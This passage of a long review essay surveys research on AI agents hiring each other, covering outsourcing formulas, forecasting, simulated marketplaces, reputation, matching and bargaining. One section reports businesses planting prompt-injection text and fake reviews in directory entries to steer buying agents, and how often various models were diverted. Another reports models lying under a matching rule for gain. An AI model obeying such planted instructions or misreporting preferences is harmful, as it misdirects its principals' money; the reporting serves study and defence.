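At that price, a client could do all 240 tasks itself for about half a cent. Outsourcing just one task to the budget service costs 160 times as much as doing all 240 in-house. Outsourcing 27 tasks, about 11.4% of them, would cost at least $21.60, so no choice of contractors could have saved money.

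The 20.3% would be a problem even with different prices. If a client outsources 11.4% of its tasks and all tasks cost the same to do locally, it can save at most 11.4%, and only if the contractors charge nothing. It could save more by outsourcing its most expensive tasks, but the share of tasks outsourced and the share of random choices are both 11.4%, which suggests that every outsourced task came from the random draw and none from the ranking rule.

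Bhatt and colleagues report an average TOPSIS score of 0.841 for this run, which doesn't fit this reading because they give random choices a fixed score of 0.5. The average may include high-scoring contractors that the client turned down because its confidence was too low. Either way, outsourcing nothing would have been the right decision at those prices.

The paper also reports savings of up to 344.4% on individual tasks, but a saving above 100% would require the contractor to pay the client. The percentage may be the saving divided by the contractor's price instead of by the local cost. The local cost would then have to be 4.4 times the contractor's price, or at least $3.56, which is far more than $0.00002.

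The number of tasks is also unclear. No whole number of tasks out of 240 rounds to 11.4%, but four out of 35 does. Bhatt and colleagues mention four confirmed requests to the model providers in one place, 28 in another and 240 in a third. If the true figures were four tasks out of 35 with random choices and two out of 35 without, the contrast between 20.3% and 1.9% would be due to just two extra tasks. If the runs did have 240 and 35 tasks, they also differed in size and in the types of task, so the comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of the random choices.

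Bhatt and colleagues conclude that exploration is essential and call the dependence on it a design flaw. They also write that the client kept its tasks because doing them locally was much cheaper. At the prices they use, the cost difference is enough to explain the client's choice, and exploration could only have made the client worse off.

Bhatt and colleagues posted the paper on 2 June 2025 and do not seem to have revised it since. Nobody seems to have published a reply or tried to reproduce the results. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name COALESCE for an unrelated algorithm that divides a task among agents.

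### Can an agent fill in the formula?

The list of costs doesn't depend on any of these results. A client will often decide wrongly if it compares its own computing bill with a contractor's price and leaves out integration, delay and the other work it could be doing. But the list is useful only if the client can estimate those costs before the work starts.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave six models 93 software problems, asked each model how likely it was to solve each problem in one attempt and how many tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) it would use, and compared the answers with actual attempts. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the problems, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. GPT-5.2 estimated that it would use about 2,900 tokens per problem and used 25,000. Gemini 3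 Pro estimated 1,800 and used 56,000. Only two of the six models forecast their successes better than they would have by giving their average success rate every time.

Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model a summary of its own past results. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. But the models were still poor at predicting which problems they would solve, and across all six models, the forecasts remained slightly less accurate than using the average success rate for every problem.

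COALESCE has a similar correction for costs. After each job, the client moves its estimate 10% to 30% of the way towards the actual cost. That would help a client that always guesses too low, but it would not help much with deciding which of two unfamiliar tasks to outsource, which is the decision the formula is for. Newer models may forecast better than these six.

### Who pays for the first job

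The problem of contractors without a record is real, regardless of how reliable the exploration results are. The best evidence comes from a market for human workers. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, ran an experiment on oDesk, a website where employers hire people for remote work. Of 3,767 applicants for data-entry jobs who asked for $3 an hour or less, Pallais hired 952 at random for about ten hours each and rated them publicly. Over the next two months, the job roughly tripled the earnings of the inexperienced workers. Their prospects improved as soon as the ratings appeared, but not before then, when other employers could see only that someone had hired them.

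Pallais argues that employers hire too few untried workers because the employer pays to find out how good a worker is, while the worker and rival employers get much of the benefit. Under plausible assumptions, Pallais's experiment was worth more to the market than it cost, although the work itself was of no use to anyone.

The same reasoning applies to a client that spends 35 cents a task on random trials. If it publishes the results, its rivals can hire the good newcomers without paying for any trials. Each client would therefore prefer that the others explore while it makes no random choices itself.

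According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), clients in new agent marketplaces find it hard to identify capable agents that don't yet have a substantial work history, because entry is easy and verification is limited. Random trials are also easy to exploit in such a market. A party that adds thirty false identities to a list of thirty honest contractors gets half of the randomly assigned jobs.

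Newer designs haven't solved this either. The reputation system in *Anduin* (2026) rates contractors from records of who has paid whom, so a newly listed contractor has no rating until a client with a related payment history hires it.

A newcomer could instead offer a deposit that it loses if the work fails. The bookkeeping agent would need a $7 deposit to make it worth trying a newcomer that charges $2 and has an expected failure rate of 50%. A contractor that knows it fails 5% of the time would expect to lose 35 cents per job, which it can afford if the work costs it $1.50. One that knows it fails 45% of the time would expect to lose $3.15, more than its whole fee, and would stay away. Like escrow, the deposit only works if someone can tell when the work has failed.

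## Magentic Marketplace: how buying agents choose a supplier

COALESCE gives the client a formula for ranking contractors. A client built on a language model can also choose without a formula, by reading what the candidates write and asking them questions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how well this works. Their agents made good purchases when they had a few well-matched candidates, did worse with a longer list, and mostly bought from the first business to make an offer.

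### The market and its measure of success

The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version of the market and contractors such as home-improvement firms in the other. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 and 300. All the customers and businesses are invented, and a language model acts for each.

The customer's agent is the client. It receives a request for one to three items or services, plus one or two conditions, such as a crew with background checks. It searches a directory of businesses, writes to some of them, receives priced offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and it knows what the items cost on average.

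Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price. If a repair costs $500 on average, the customer values it at $1,000, and a firm that meets every requirement for $450 leaves the customer $550 better off. A firm that charges $450 but lacks the background checks the customer asked for leaves the customer $450 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. If everyone pays the average price and a quarter of customers buy something unsuitable, welfare is half what it would be if every purchase were suitable.

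The simulation ends when the client pays, and no firm carries out any repairs. It therefore tests how clients choose a firm. It doesn't include effort that clients can't observe, ratings or repeat business.

### Better search helps, more options hurt

With keyword search, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than either picking at random among the businesses that sell the right items or picking the cheapest of them without checking the other conditions. When the search instead returned the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Much of the loss under keyword search therefore came from failing to find the right businesses.

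Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of keyword results from 3 to 100. The welfare figures below come from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post.

| Client's model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | −6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | −8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | −21% |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 | −30% |
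| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | −67% |

The paper reports GPT-5's loss as 44%, which would leave it with about 1,100. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so neither figure shows how it would perform with more reasoning.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini contacted more than a hundred but did worse than with three. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context and also make early offers, which the agent tends to accept.

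A short list helps only if it includes the right business. This is a reason for a client with hundreds of candidates to apply a strict filter first, like the skill match in COALESCE, and have the language model judge only the few that pass.

### The first offer usually wins

In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues recorded whether clients accepted the first, second or third offer to arrive. GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B took the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%, and GPT-OSS-20B 80%. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, and it still accepted the third offer only 13% of the time.

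The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. The data don't support such a precise range. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on about fifteen purchases, and GPT-4.1's ratio is 4.5, which is below the range. But the preference for the fastest business is far too strong to be chance.

The agents may not have turned down better offers. Bansal and colleagues mention no difference in quality between the offers in this test, and a companion test of list order used three identical businesses. If the three offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first. It is still worrying that some agents never waited for a second offer, because they could not have known whether it was better.

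Suppose, with invented figures, that two contractors each offer to process the bookkeeping agent's invoices for $2. One fails 5% of the time, so hiring it costs $3.00 on average after checking and repairs. The other fails 14% of the time, so hiring it costs $3.90. The agent would spend $4 doing the job itself, so both offers are acceptable. If the worse contractor always replies first, and clients accept the first offer for 900 of 1,000 such jobs and the better contractor's offer for the rest, they save $190 in total by outsourcing. They would have saved $1,000 by always choosing the better contractor.

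The better contractor gets 100 jobs. If each costs it $1.50, it earns $50. Cutting its failure rate to 1% or its price to $1.80 would bring in hardly any more work, because most clients pay before they read its offer. Spending $200 on faster servers that put its offer first would bring in 800 more jobs, which would earn another $400 before the cost of the servers. Its rival can buy faster servers too, and can fund them by running a cheaper model, as long as its offers still look acceptable.

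The Contract Net's bidding deadline avoided this problem. An agent marketplace could also avoid it by holding all offers until a set time and then showing them together in random order.

That should work if language models properly compare options shown side by side, and newer evidence suggests that most do. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five small or older models picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, took the hotels themselves into account, although the most order-sensitive of them still picked the first-listed one 81% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shoppers strongly favour options listed early.

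Kireyev's models also differed widely in their preferences. From the same lists, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. COALESCE's client has explicit weights for cost and reliability, which its principal can read and change. A client that chooses by its own judgement has only implicit weights, and its principal would have to run a test like Kireyev's to discover them.

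Neither study tests offers that arrive one after another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all of their models in the Microsoft study, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but nobody seems to have repeated the arrival-order test with the newer models.

Training can probably weaken the bias. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example with the roles reversed, where a selling agent faces three buyers who all open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued only the buyer who had bid $10.50, although one of the others could have paid far more. After reinforcement learning, it quoted its list price to all three, saw who raised their bid most, and sold to that buyer for $32.50. It captured 84.7% of the available gain, up from 1.5% before training. This is a single pair of transcripts,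 but it counts against Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that the bias may be a deeper limitation of language models.

### False credentials, invented reviews and hidden instructions

Some businesses in the Microsoft market put manipulative text in their directory entries. Part of it imitated dishonest advertising, with false awards, made-up customer reviews, or alarming claims about competitors. The rest was prompt injection, text written as if it were instructions to the client's agent, to steer its choice.

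| Client's model | Effect of dishonest advertising | Effect of hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Small, except that the strongest version cut honest restaurants' average payments to 1.6 out of a possible 3 |
| GPT-4o | Some payments diverted | Often all payments diverted |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clearly more payments diverted | Often all payments diverted |
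| Qwen3-4B | Clearly more payments diverted | Often all payments diverted |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, bought too little for anyone to tell. (A chart caption in the blog post calls GPT-4.1 much more vulnerable than Gemini, which contradicts the paper and may be a slip for GPT-4o.)

The two kinds of manipulation call for different remedies. An agent should never take orders from a supplier's advertisement, so obeying hidden instructions is always an error, and better models made it less often. Certificates can be real, so it is better to check them with the issuer than to ignore them all. A client that ignores every credential is hard to fool, but good contractors then can't use real certificates to stand out, and the client faces the market for lemons again.

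Later work suggests that stronger models can still be swayed by advertising. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to recommend either a well-known brand or a fictional one with identical specifications. The models normally favoured the known brand, but adding claims of clinical trials or satisfied users to the fictional brand's description reversed that preference 50% to 73% of the time. When the description claimed false authority, GPT switched in 15% of cases if the claims were subtle, 69% if they were moderate and 93% if they were aggressive. Gemini went from 12% to 99% to 100%, while Claude was most susceptible to moderate claims. A customer would have lost nothing by switching, since the products were identical. But contractors with similar Agent Cards also look identical to a client, even if they differ, so an unchecked claim could decide who gets the job.

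### Letting a rule make the match

A marketplace could also take the final choice away from the agents. Each agent would submit a ranking of possible partners, and a fixed rule would determine the matches. Economists have studied such rules for decades, mainly for assigning students to schools and doctors to hospitals.

The best-known matching method is deferred acceptance. Suppose clients X and Y both want contractor A, and A would rather work for Y. X applies first, and A holds the application without committing. When Y applies, A switches to Y, and X applies to its second choice, contractor B. If A had accepted X's application outright, A and Y would both have wanted to break their arrangements and work together. A matching is stable if it has no such pair. The order in which applications arrive does not affect the result, so agents gain nothing by replying quickly. The applying side also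 cannot gain by misstating its preferences.

These properties depend on how participants behave, and people often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with five agents on each side and 100 trials per setting. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the agents talked in randomly assigned pairs and made their own deals, the matching was stable in at most 60% of trials in any setting. More matchings were stable when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and in a few settings nearly all of them were.

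In the two settings that Hoshino and colleagues compared with an earlier human experiment, the models ranked their options honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, where honesty is the best strategy, against about 55% for people. Under the Boston mechanism, where lying can get a participant a better match, the models often lied and usually gained from it. Honesty is also the best strategy under top trading cycles, a more complicated rule in which participants in effect swap the places where they have priority, but Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time. Describing the task as a job market rather than school admissions made the models about four percentage points less honest on average, which matters for a market in which agents hire each other.

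The models sometimes named the matching rule in their reasoning although the instructions did not, so they may have been recalling textbook advice. Agents could not rely on such advice in a marketplace with a newly invented rule. Every agent in the experiment also knew exactly what it and everyone else wanted. A client that can't tell good contractors from bad may rank them honestly but wrongly, and no matching rule can correct for that.

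### Bargaining when one side knows more

Matching rules like these leave out prices, which agents usually have to negotiate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds.

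In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model played against itself, the agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25. The strongest models took the longest, so the habit of accepting the first offer does not seem to extend to bargaining with a single partner.

The weakest models often agreed to deals that lost money. For example, a buyer that expects to sell 40 units loses about $300 if it pays $2,700 for 60. The agents had instructions to reject such deals, but 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in one. The three flagship models never agreed to one when negotiating against themselves. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which takes little compute because the calculation is simple.

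The split of profit between buyer and seller depended mostly on how patient they were instructed to be, but also on which company made the model. When a model played against itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' flagships. A contractor running on such a model could be badly paid even for good work.

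In these negotiations the buyer had the private information, but clients more often face suppliers that know more than they do. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates this situation. An agent runs online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000, and haggles with suppliers whose true costs it cannot see. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent. Fixed rules decide each supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only puts them into words, so the agent can't talk a supplier into an absurd deal.

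Fan and colleagues tested 18 models, many of them much newer than those in the Microsoft study. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with about ¥1.43 million, but ranked sixteenth at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet finished in the middle on profit. A shop that places many orders can evidently absorb some fraud, but a client with one large job can't spread its loss across other orders. Over 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of learning to get better prices as the year went on.

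A trial with real goods suggests that people may not notice when their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of volunteers. The company secretly gave some volunteers Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Volunteers with Opus got objectively better deals, but those with Haiku did not report being at a disadvantage in a survey afterwards.

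## AI-Work: price, reputation and training in a simulated job market

Unlike Microsoft's simulated market, which ends after the first purchase, AI-Work has the same contractors compete for 100 rounds. Their results change their reputations, and they can give up a round's income to improve their skills. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar presented AI-Work in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They modelled it on freelance websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, and note that similar sites for AI agents, such as ClawGig and ClawTasks, appeared in early 2026.

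The simulation gives good evidence that contractors undercut each other when they can see past winning prices, but much weaker evidence about what makes them invest in their skills.

### Bidding or training

The standard version has four types of task and four jobs of each type. Each job has an 80% chance of being on offer in any round, with a budget of roughly $4 to $10. In each round, a contractor either bids or trains. If it bids, it lists up to five jobs in order of preference, with a price for each, and can win up to three. If it trains, it earns nothing that round but gets better at one type of task.

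A contractor's skill at each type of task is a number between 0 and 1 that is hidden from everyone, including the contractor. It starts at 0.4, and each training session closes a tenth of the gap between the current skill and 1. The first session therefore raises it to 0.46, and reaching 0.90 takes 17 sessions. Everyone can see each contractor's reputation, which the market tracks separately for each type of task, as well as each contractor's total earnings and the winners of recent jobs.

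In the main experiments, contractors do no actual work, unlike in *Diagon* (2026), where they deliver real results. The simulation sets the quality of each job to the contractor's skill, varied randomly by about 5%, so contractors can't choose to put in less effort. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) proposed a model in which contractors also decide how much effort to put into a job. AI-Work replaces that decision with a choice between bidding and training, so it models hidden quality but not hidden effort.

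Contractors also give up little by bidding instead of training, because a contractor that bids and wins nothing gets a free training session in the task type of its first-choice job. To train in a task type, a contractor can therefore bid a high price for a job of that type. It will either lose and get the same training, or win and be paid well. The language models may not have inferred this, because they were told only that the platform "may" give feedback after a failed bid.

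### Choosing by price and reputation

The clients in AI-Work are not agents. The platform ranks the bids for each job by a fixed formula:

score = reputation^0.6 × (bid / budget)^(−0.4).

A contractor with a reputation of 0.7 that bids 50% of the budget scores 1.07, while one with a reputation of 0.9 that bids 90% scores 0.98, so the cheaper contractor ranks higher. The contractor with the higher reputation would have to bid less than 73% of the budget to outrank it. In general, two contractors tie when the ratio of their prices equals the ratio of their reputations raised to the power of 1.5, so a contractor with twice the reputation can charge about 2.8 times as much and still tie.

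Chiu and colleagues add a little random noise to the ranking to represent preferences that the formula leaves out. In the example, the cheaper contractor would still rank higher about 98% of the time. The platform then matches jobs to contractors by deferred acceptance, with jobs as the proposing side.

The formula leaves out what a failure would cost the client. Suppose the bookkeeping agent used it for the invoices, with a budget of $4, and reputation equaled the chance of success. A contractor with a reputation of 0.4 that bids $0.60 would score 1.23, while one with a reputation of 0.95 that bids $2.40 would score 1.19. The agent would hire the lower bidder, although its expected total cost, including checking and failures, would be $7.10, compared with $3.40 for the other contractor.

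A fixed formula also cannot fall for invented reviews or rush to accept the first offer, as some language models did in Microsoft's market. Chiu and colleagues repeated their market-rule experiments with other formulas, but those results provide little evidence about markets in which language models choose.

### A reputation that forgets

After each job, the market halves the contractor's old evidence for that type of task and adds the new result:

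good = old good / 2 + quality

bad = old bad / 2 + (1 − quality)

reputation = (good + recent average) / (good + bad + 1).

The recent average is the mean of the last five scores that any contractor received for that type of task, or 0.5 if there are none. It replaces the fixed starting assumption in the basic Beta formula.

Suppose the recent average stays at 0.6. A new contractor starts with a reputation of 0.60. If it delivers a job with a quality of 0.9, its reputation rises to 0.75, and a second such job raises it to 0.78. Further jobs of that quality bring it no higher than 0.80, because the halving keeps the total evidence below two jobs' worth and the average always counts as one more. If the contractor then fails a job completely, its reputation drops to 0.50. Two more jobs of quality 0.9 raise it to 0.725.

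This score falls quickly if an owner replaces a contractor's model with a worse one. Old evidence loses weight only when new evidence arrives, so the score doesn't sink towards zero while a contractor is idle, as COALESCE's does. However, it makes good and bad contractors look more alike than they are. A contractor whose quality is always 0.3 levels off at a reputation of 0.40, half that of a contractor whose work is three times as good. Under the selection formula, the better contractor can charge 2.8 times as much, although its true quality would justify 5.2 times.

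Starting newcomers at the average reputation gives them a reasonable chance of a first job, but it also rewards whitewashing. The contractor that fell to 0.50 would be better off under a new name, with a reputation of 0.60, and so would any other contractor with a below-average rating. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, by contrast, restarting has a cost. AI-Work avoids this problem because its contractors cannot change identities. In an open market, a lower starting value would discourage whitewashing but make it harder for honest newcomers to find work.

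Contractors in AI-Work can also build a record through training. After every training session, the market publishes a test score and counts it towards the contractor's reputation, just like a job. A newcomer can therefore prove itself without any client paying for a trial. But the score equals the contractor's exact skill, so quality is much less hidden than it would be in practice. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real performance.

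### Eight models in one market

Chiu and colleagues ran a market ten times with eight language models and two simple programs as contractors. The "Specialist" program follows a fixed order of tasks and bids 90% of the budget. The "Greedy" program seeks the jobs with the highest budgets and bids 80%.

| Contractor | Share of all income | Average winning bid, as share of budget | Win rate | Rounds spent training |
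|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 92.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 58.9% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78% | 55.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 47.1% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79% | 44.6% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76% | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Specialist | 7.1% | 91% | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| Greedy | 5.2% | 80% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
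| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 18.6% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, came first by bidding far less than the others. Its lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its market share, 11.1% to 18.9%, overlaps with those of the next six models. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may bid differently.

GPT-OSS's lead over GPT-5 also depends on contractors in AI-Work paying nothing for computing. Judging by the average prices, GPT-OSS did about 39% more work than GPT-5, measured by the jobs' budgets, for only 3% more income. If doing a job had cost contractors 7% of its budget, GPT-5 would have made slightly more profit.

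More training was not associated with higher earnings. Gemini trained the most of the eight models and had the highest average reputation, 3.36 out of 5, but came fifth in earnings. GPT-5 hardly trained and came second. The table seems to leave out the free training sessions that follow failed bids. Greedy trains 10% of the time by design and lost most of its bids, so counting those sessions would put its training rate well above the listed 11.1%. The free sessions probably explain why Greedy's average reputation was 3.33, almost as high as Gemini's.

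The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. In separate markets where every language-model contractor ran on GPT-5, those told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead won about 1.5 times the market share of those told only to reason step by step. When Chiu and colleagues tested the three parts separately, self-assessment helped most. This fits Fradkin and Krishnan's finding that language models are poor at predicting their own success, since a contractor that misjudges its skill will bid on the wrong jobs. But if every contractor had the same instructions, none would gain market share from them.

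### Showing past prices

Contractors normally see who won a job and what its budget was, but not the winning bid. Chiu and colleagues also ran the market with the previous round's winning bids visible. A contractor that sees a job go for $7 can offer $6.50 next time, and its rivals can do the same.

They compared the two rules in ten versions of the market, which differed in selection formulas, reputation settings and other features. By the last ten rounds, the average winning bid was 61% of the budget with visible prices and 71% without. Winning bids were lower with visible prices in all ten versions, making this one of the study's two most dependable results, along with a similarly consistent one on paying for quality. The explanation is less certain. Chiu and colleagues write that the effect is strongest when clients more readily accept a low price in place of a good reputation, but in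 that version winning bids fell by only six percentage points, a smaller drop than in eight of the other nine.

Lower prices are good for clients as long as the quality of the work stays the same. It does in AI-Work because contractors there, unlike real ones, cannot save money by doing a job badly.

Chiu and colleagues also report that contractors train less when prices are visible, but their checks hardly support this. In the last ten rounds, training fell in five of the ten versions, rose in three and stayed the same in two. Over whole runs, contractors trained in 19.4% of rounds with visible prices and 19.3% without.

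### Paying for quality

In the standard version, the winner of a job receives the price it bid, whatever the quality of its work. The alternative is to multiply the bid by the quality, so that a contractor that bids $8 and delivers work with a quality of 0.6 receives $4.80.

With this rule, clients' average utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66, and it rose in all ten versions of the market. Contractors also trained more often, in 23.7% of rounds instead of 19.3%. Over whole runs, training increased in eight of the ten versions, but in the last ten rounds it was higher in only four.

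Such a small increase in training can hardly have doubled the clients' utility. If the utility measure takes price into account, as the selection score does, a simpler explanation for much of the gain is that clients paid less for poor work. In that case, some of the benefit to clients came out of the contractors' income.

In AI-Work, the simulation supplies the exact quality of each job. A real client that did its own grading could save money by giving a low grade, which would reduce the contractor's reputation as well as its pay. Chiu and colleagues did not model dishonest feedback or disputes.

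### When one contractor can take every job

A human freelancer can do only so much work at once, but an AI agent can take on more by running copies of itself. If each contractor is limited to one job, 16 jobs need 16 contractors, but if the limit is eight, the two contractors with the best scores can take them all.

Chiu and colleagues measured inequality among contractors with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 if one contractor gets everything. It was 0.70 in a market with one type of task and 0.24 in a market with 64 types. Contractors have a separate reputation for each type, so they can specialise, and a leader in one type has no advantage in the others.

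The contractors in this experiment acted at random. In later runs with language models, increasing the number of task types from 4 to 16 lowered the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57 with 64 contractors, and from 0.55 to 0.42 with 32. The change is in the same direction as with random contractors, though each figure comes from only five runs.

A real market might benefit less from variety. In AI-Work, training for one type of task doesn't improve a contractor's skill at the others. A strong language model tends to be good at many kinds of work, so a contractor that runs on one could lead in dozens of categories.

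Chiu and colleagues suggest that a platform could give contractors with lower reputations more jobs than their scores would earn them. Like COALESCE's random choices, this would give clients somewhat lower quality now in return for more competition later. There is little other research on this. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), which also proposes simulating markets to track market share and concentration, describes dominance and entry in agent marketplaces as largely unexplored.

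### When every client picks the same contractor

AI-Work's platform matches all the jobs at once, and when a contractor has its three jobs, the rest go to others. If clients instead choose independently and contractors accept every request, clients can crowd onto a few top-rated contractors, which then deliver late and lose their good reputations, as Yu, Miao and colleagues point out in *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents* (2013).

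*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,000 clients and 200 contractors. Half of the contractors did the work correctly 90% of the time, and the other half only 10% of the time. Each client chose the contractor with the best record 85% of the time and picked one at random otherwise. Contractors could handle only ten requests at a time, and clients rated late work as a failure. The good contractors should have scored 0.9, but their scores averaged between 0.43 and 0.53, depending on what they did with overdue jobs.

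Reputation scores also moved in cycles. In a second simulation, Yu followed one good contractor whose reputation rose to about 0.8 within 15 rounds. Clients then sent it more requests than it could handle, and it spent about the next 250 rounds working through the backlog. Most of its work was good but late, and its reputation fell to about 0.1. By then few clients were requesting it, so it caught up. A few clients later rediscovered it by chance, and the cycle began again. A client that saw only the score could not tell whether the contractor was overloaded or did poor work. Recording lateness separately from quality would at least have shown the difference.

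Yu's remedy is for contractors to turn work down. For each type of task, a contractor calculates

V × reputation × value of the task − number of such jobs already waiting,

where V is a constant that its owner chooses. It accepts new jobs only if the result is positive, and no more than it has the capacity for. With V = 10, a reputation of 0.8 and a task worth $5, it would stop accepting jobs once 40 were waiting. A higher V brings in more work but makes clients wait longer, and in Yu's simulation values above 100 brought the congestion back.

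When contractors accepted every request, only 23.73% of the jobs they completed were on time, whereas with Yu's rule they finished all accepted jobs on time. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, because a client whose request nobody accepted had to ask again in a later round, and that wait doesn't seem to count as lateness. But total benefit across the market was also much higher with the rule, so it did more than shift delays to before a job was accepted.

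Yu had human workers in mind, and considered unlimited capacity a generally valid assumption for markets made up entirely of software agents. That is less safe to assume for language-model agents, since every extra copy needs expensive hardware. Zhang and colleagues name computing cost as the main limit on how many jobs an agent can do at once, and expect each increase to cost more than the last because computing power is scarce. A contractor with a few rented machines could therefore suffer the backlog Yu described, while a contractor with a data centre comes to dominate the same market. The small contractor could raise its price when it was busy, which would send some clients elsewhere before its record suffered. Yu's contractors could not do this because their tasks had fixed values.

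## Diagon: agents that hire, judge and pay each other

In AI-Work, a formula sets the quality of each job and the platform picks the winners. *Diagon*, by Liu, Shang and Jin, instead lets agents hire each other for real tasks, inspect the results and decide how much to pay. A client may misjudge good work or underpay for it on purpose, a problem the earlier simulations leave out, so a contractor has reason to check the client's record too.

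The market has 25 agents, split evenly between Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent has one of five skills, such as data science or coding. A skill is a private package of instructions, documentation and helper scripts. The 234 tasks come from three existing benchmarks. There are 112 questions about data such as flight or restaurant records, 75 tasks that require correctly written function calls, and 47 professional jobs such as producing documents. Each run lasts 24 rounds, and Liu and colleagues repeated it ten times.

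### One round

At the start of a round, each agent receives tasks from its principal. It is not allowed to do them itself, so it posts them on the market as a client. The other agents see each task's description, the reward the client will collect, and the client's payment record. They submit sealed bids, each with a price and a short proposal. The client compares the prices, proposals and bidders' records, then hires one bidder or rejects them all. Tasks without a contractor go into a pool, where the reward rises until an agent accepts.

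The contractor plans the work and passes it to a temporary "worker", a separate model that also gets the contractor's skill package. The contractor chooses how powerful the worker is and pays for its computing, so it can save money by choosing a cheaper model. The client inspects the output without seeing its benchmark score and pays between 50% and 100% of the bid. The client collects the reward from its principal, and the market records the payment for both sides.

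Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest. The copy has the same model and skill but no record.

The payment rule is a compromise between paying in advance and paying only for accepted work. On a $4 contract, the client must pay $2 but can withhold the other $2 even if the work is perfect. The contractor can't appeal, so a client that withholds payment risks only damage to its record.

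### The cost of arranging a contract

Every deal takes a lot of reading and writing. Contractors study tasks and write bids, many of which lose, and the client has to read the proposals and later judge the work. All this costs about the same for a small task as for a large one. Liu and colleagues therefore make each contract cover a batch of ten units of work:

reward = 10 × 5 × reference cost / success rate

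cost = 10 × execution cost + deliberation.

The reference cost is what Claude Sonnet 4.6 spends on the task without a skill package. Dividing by the success rate makes harder tasks pay more, and the factor of 5 is a fixed markup.

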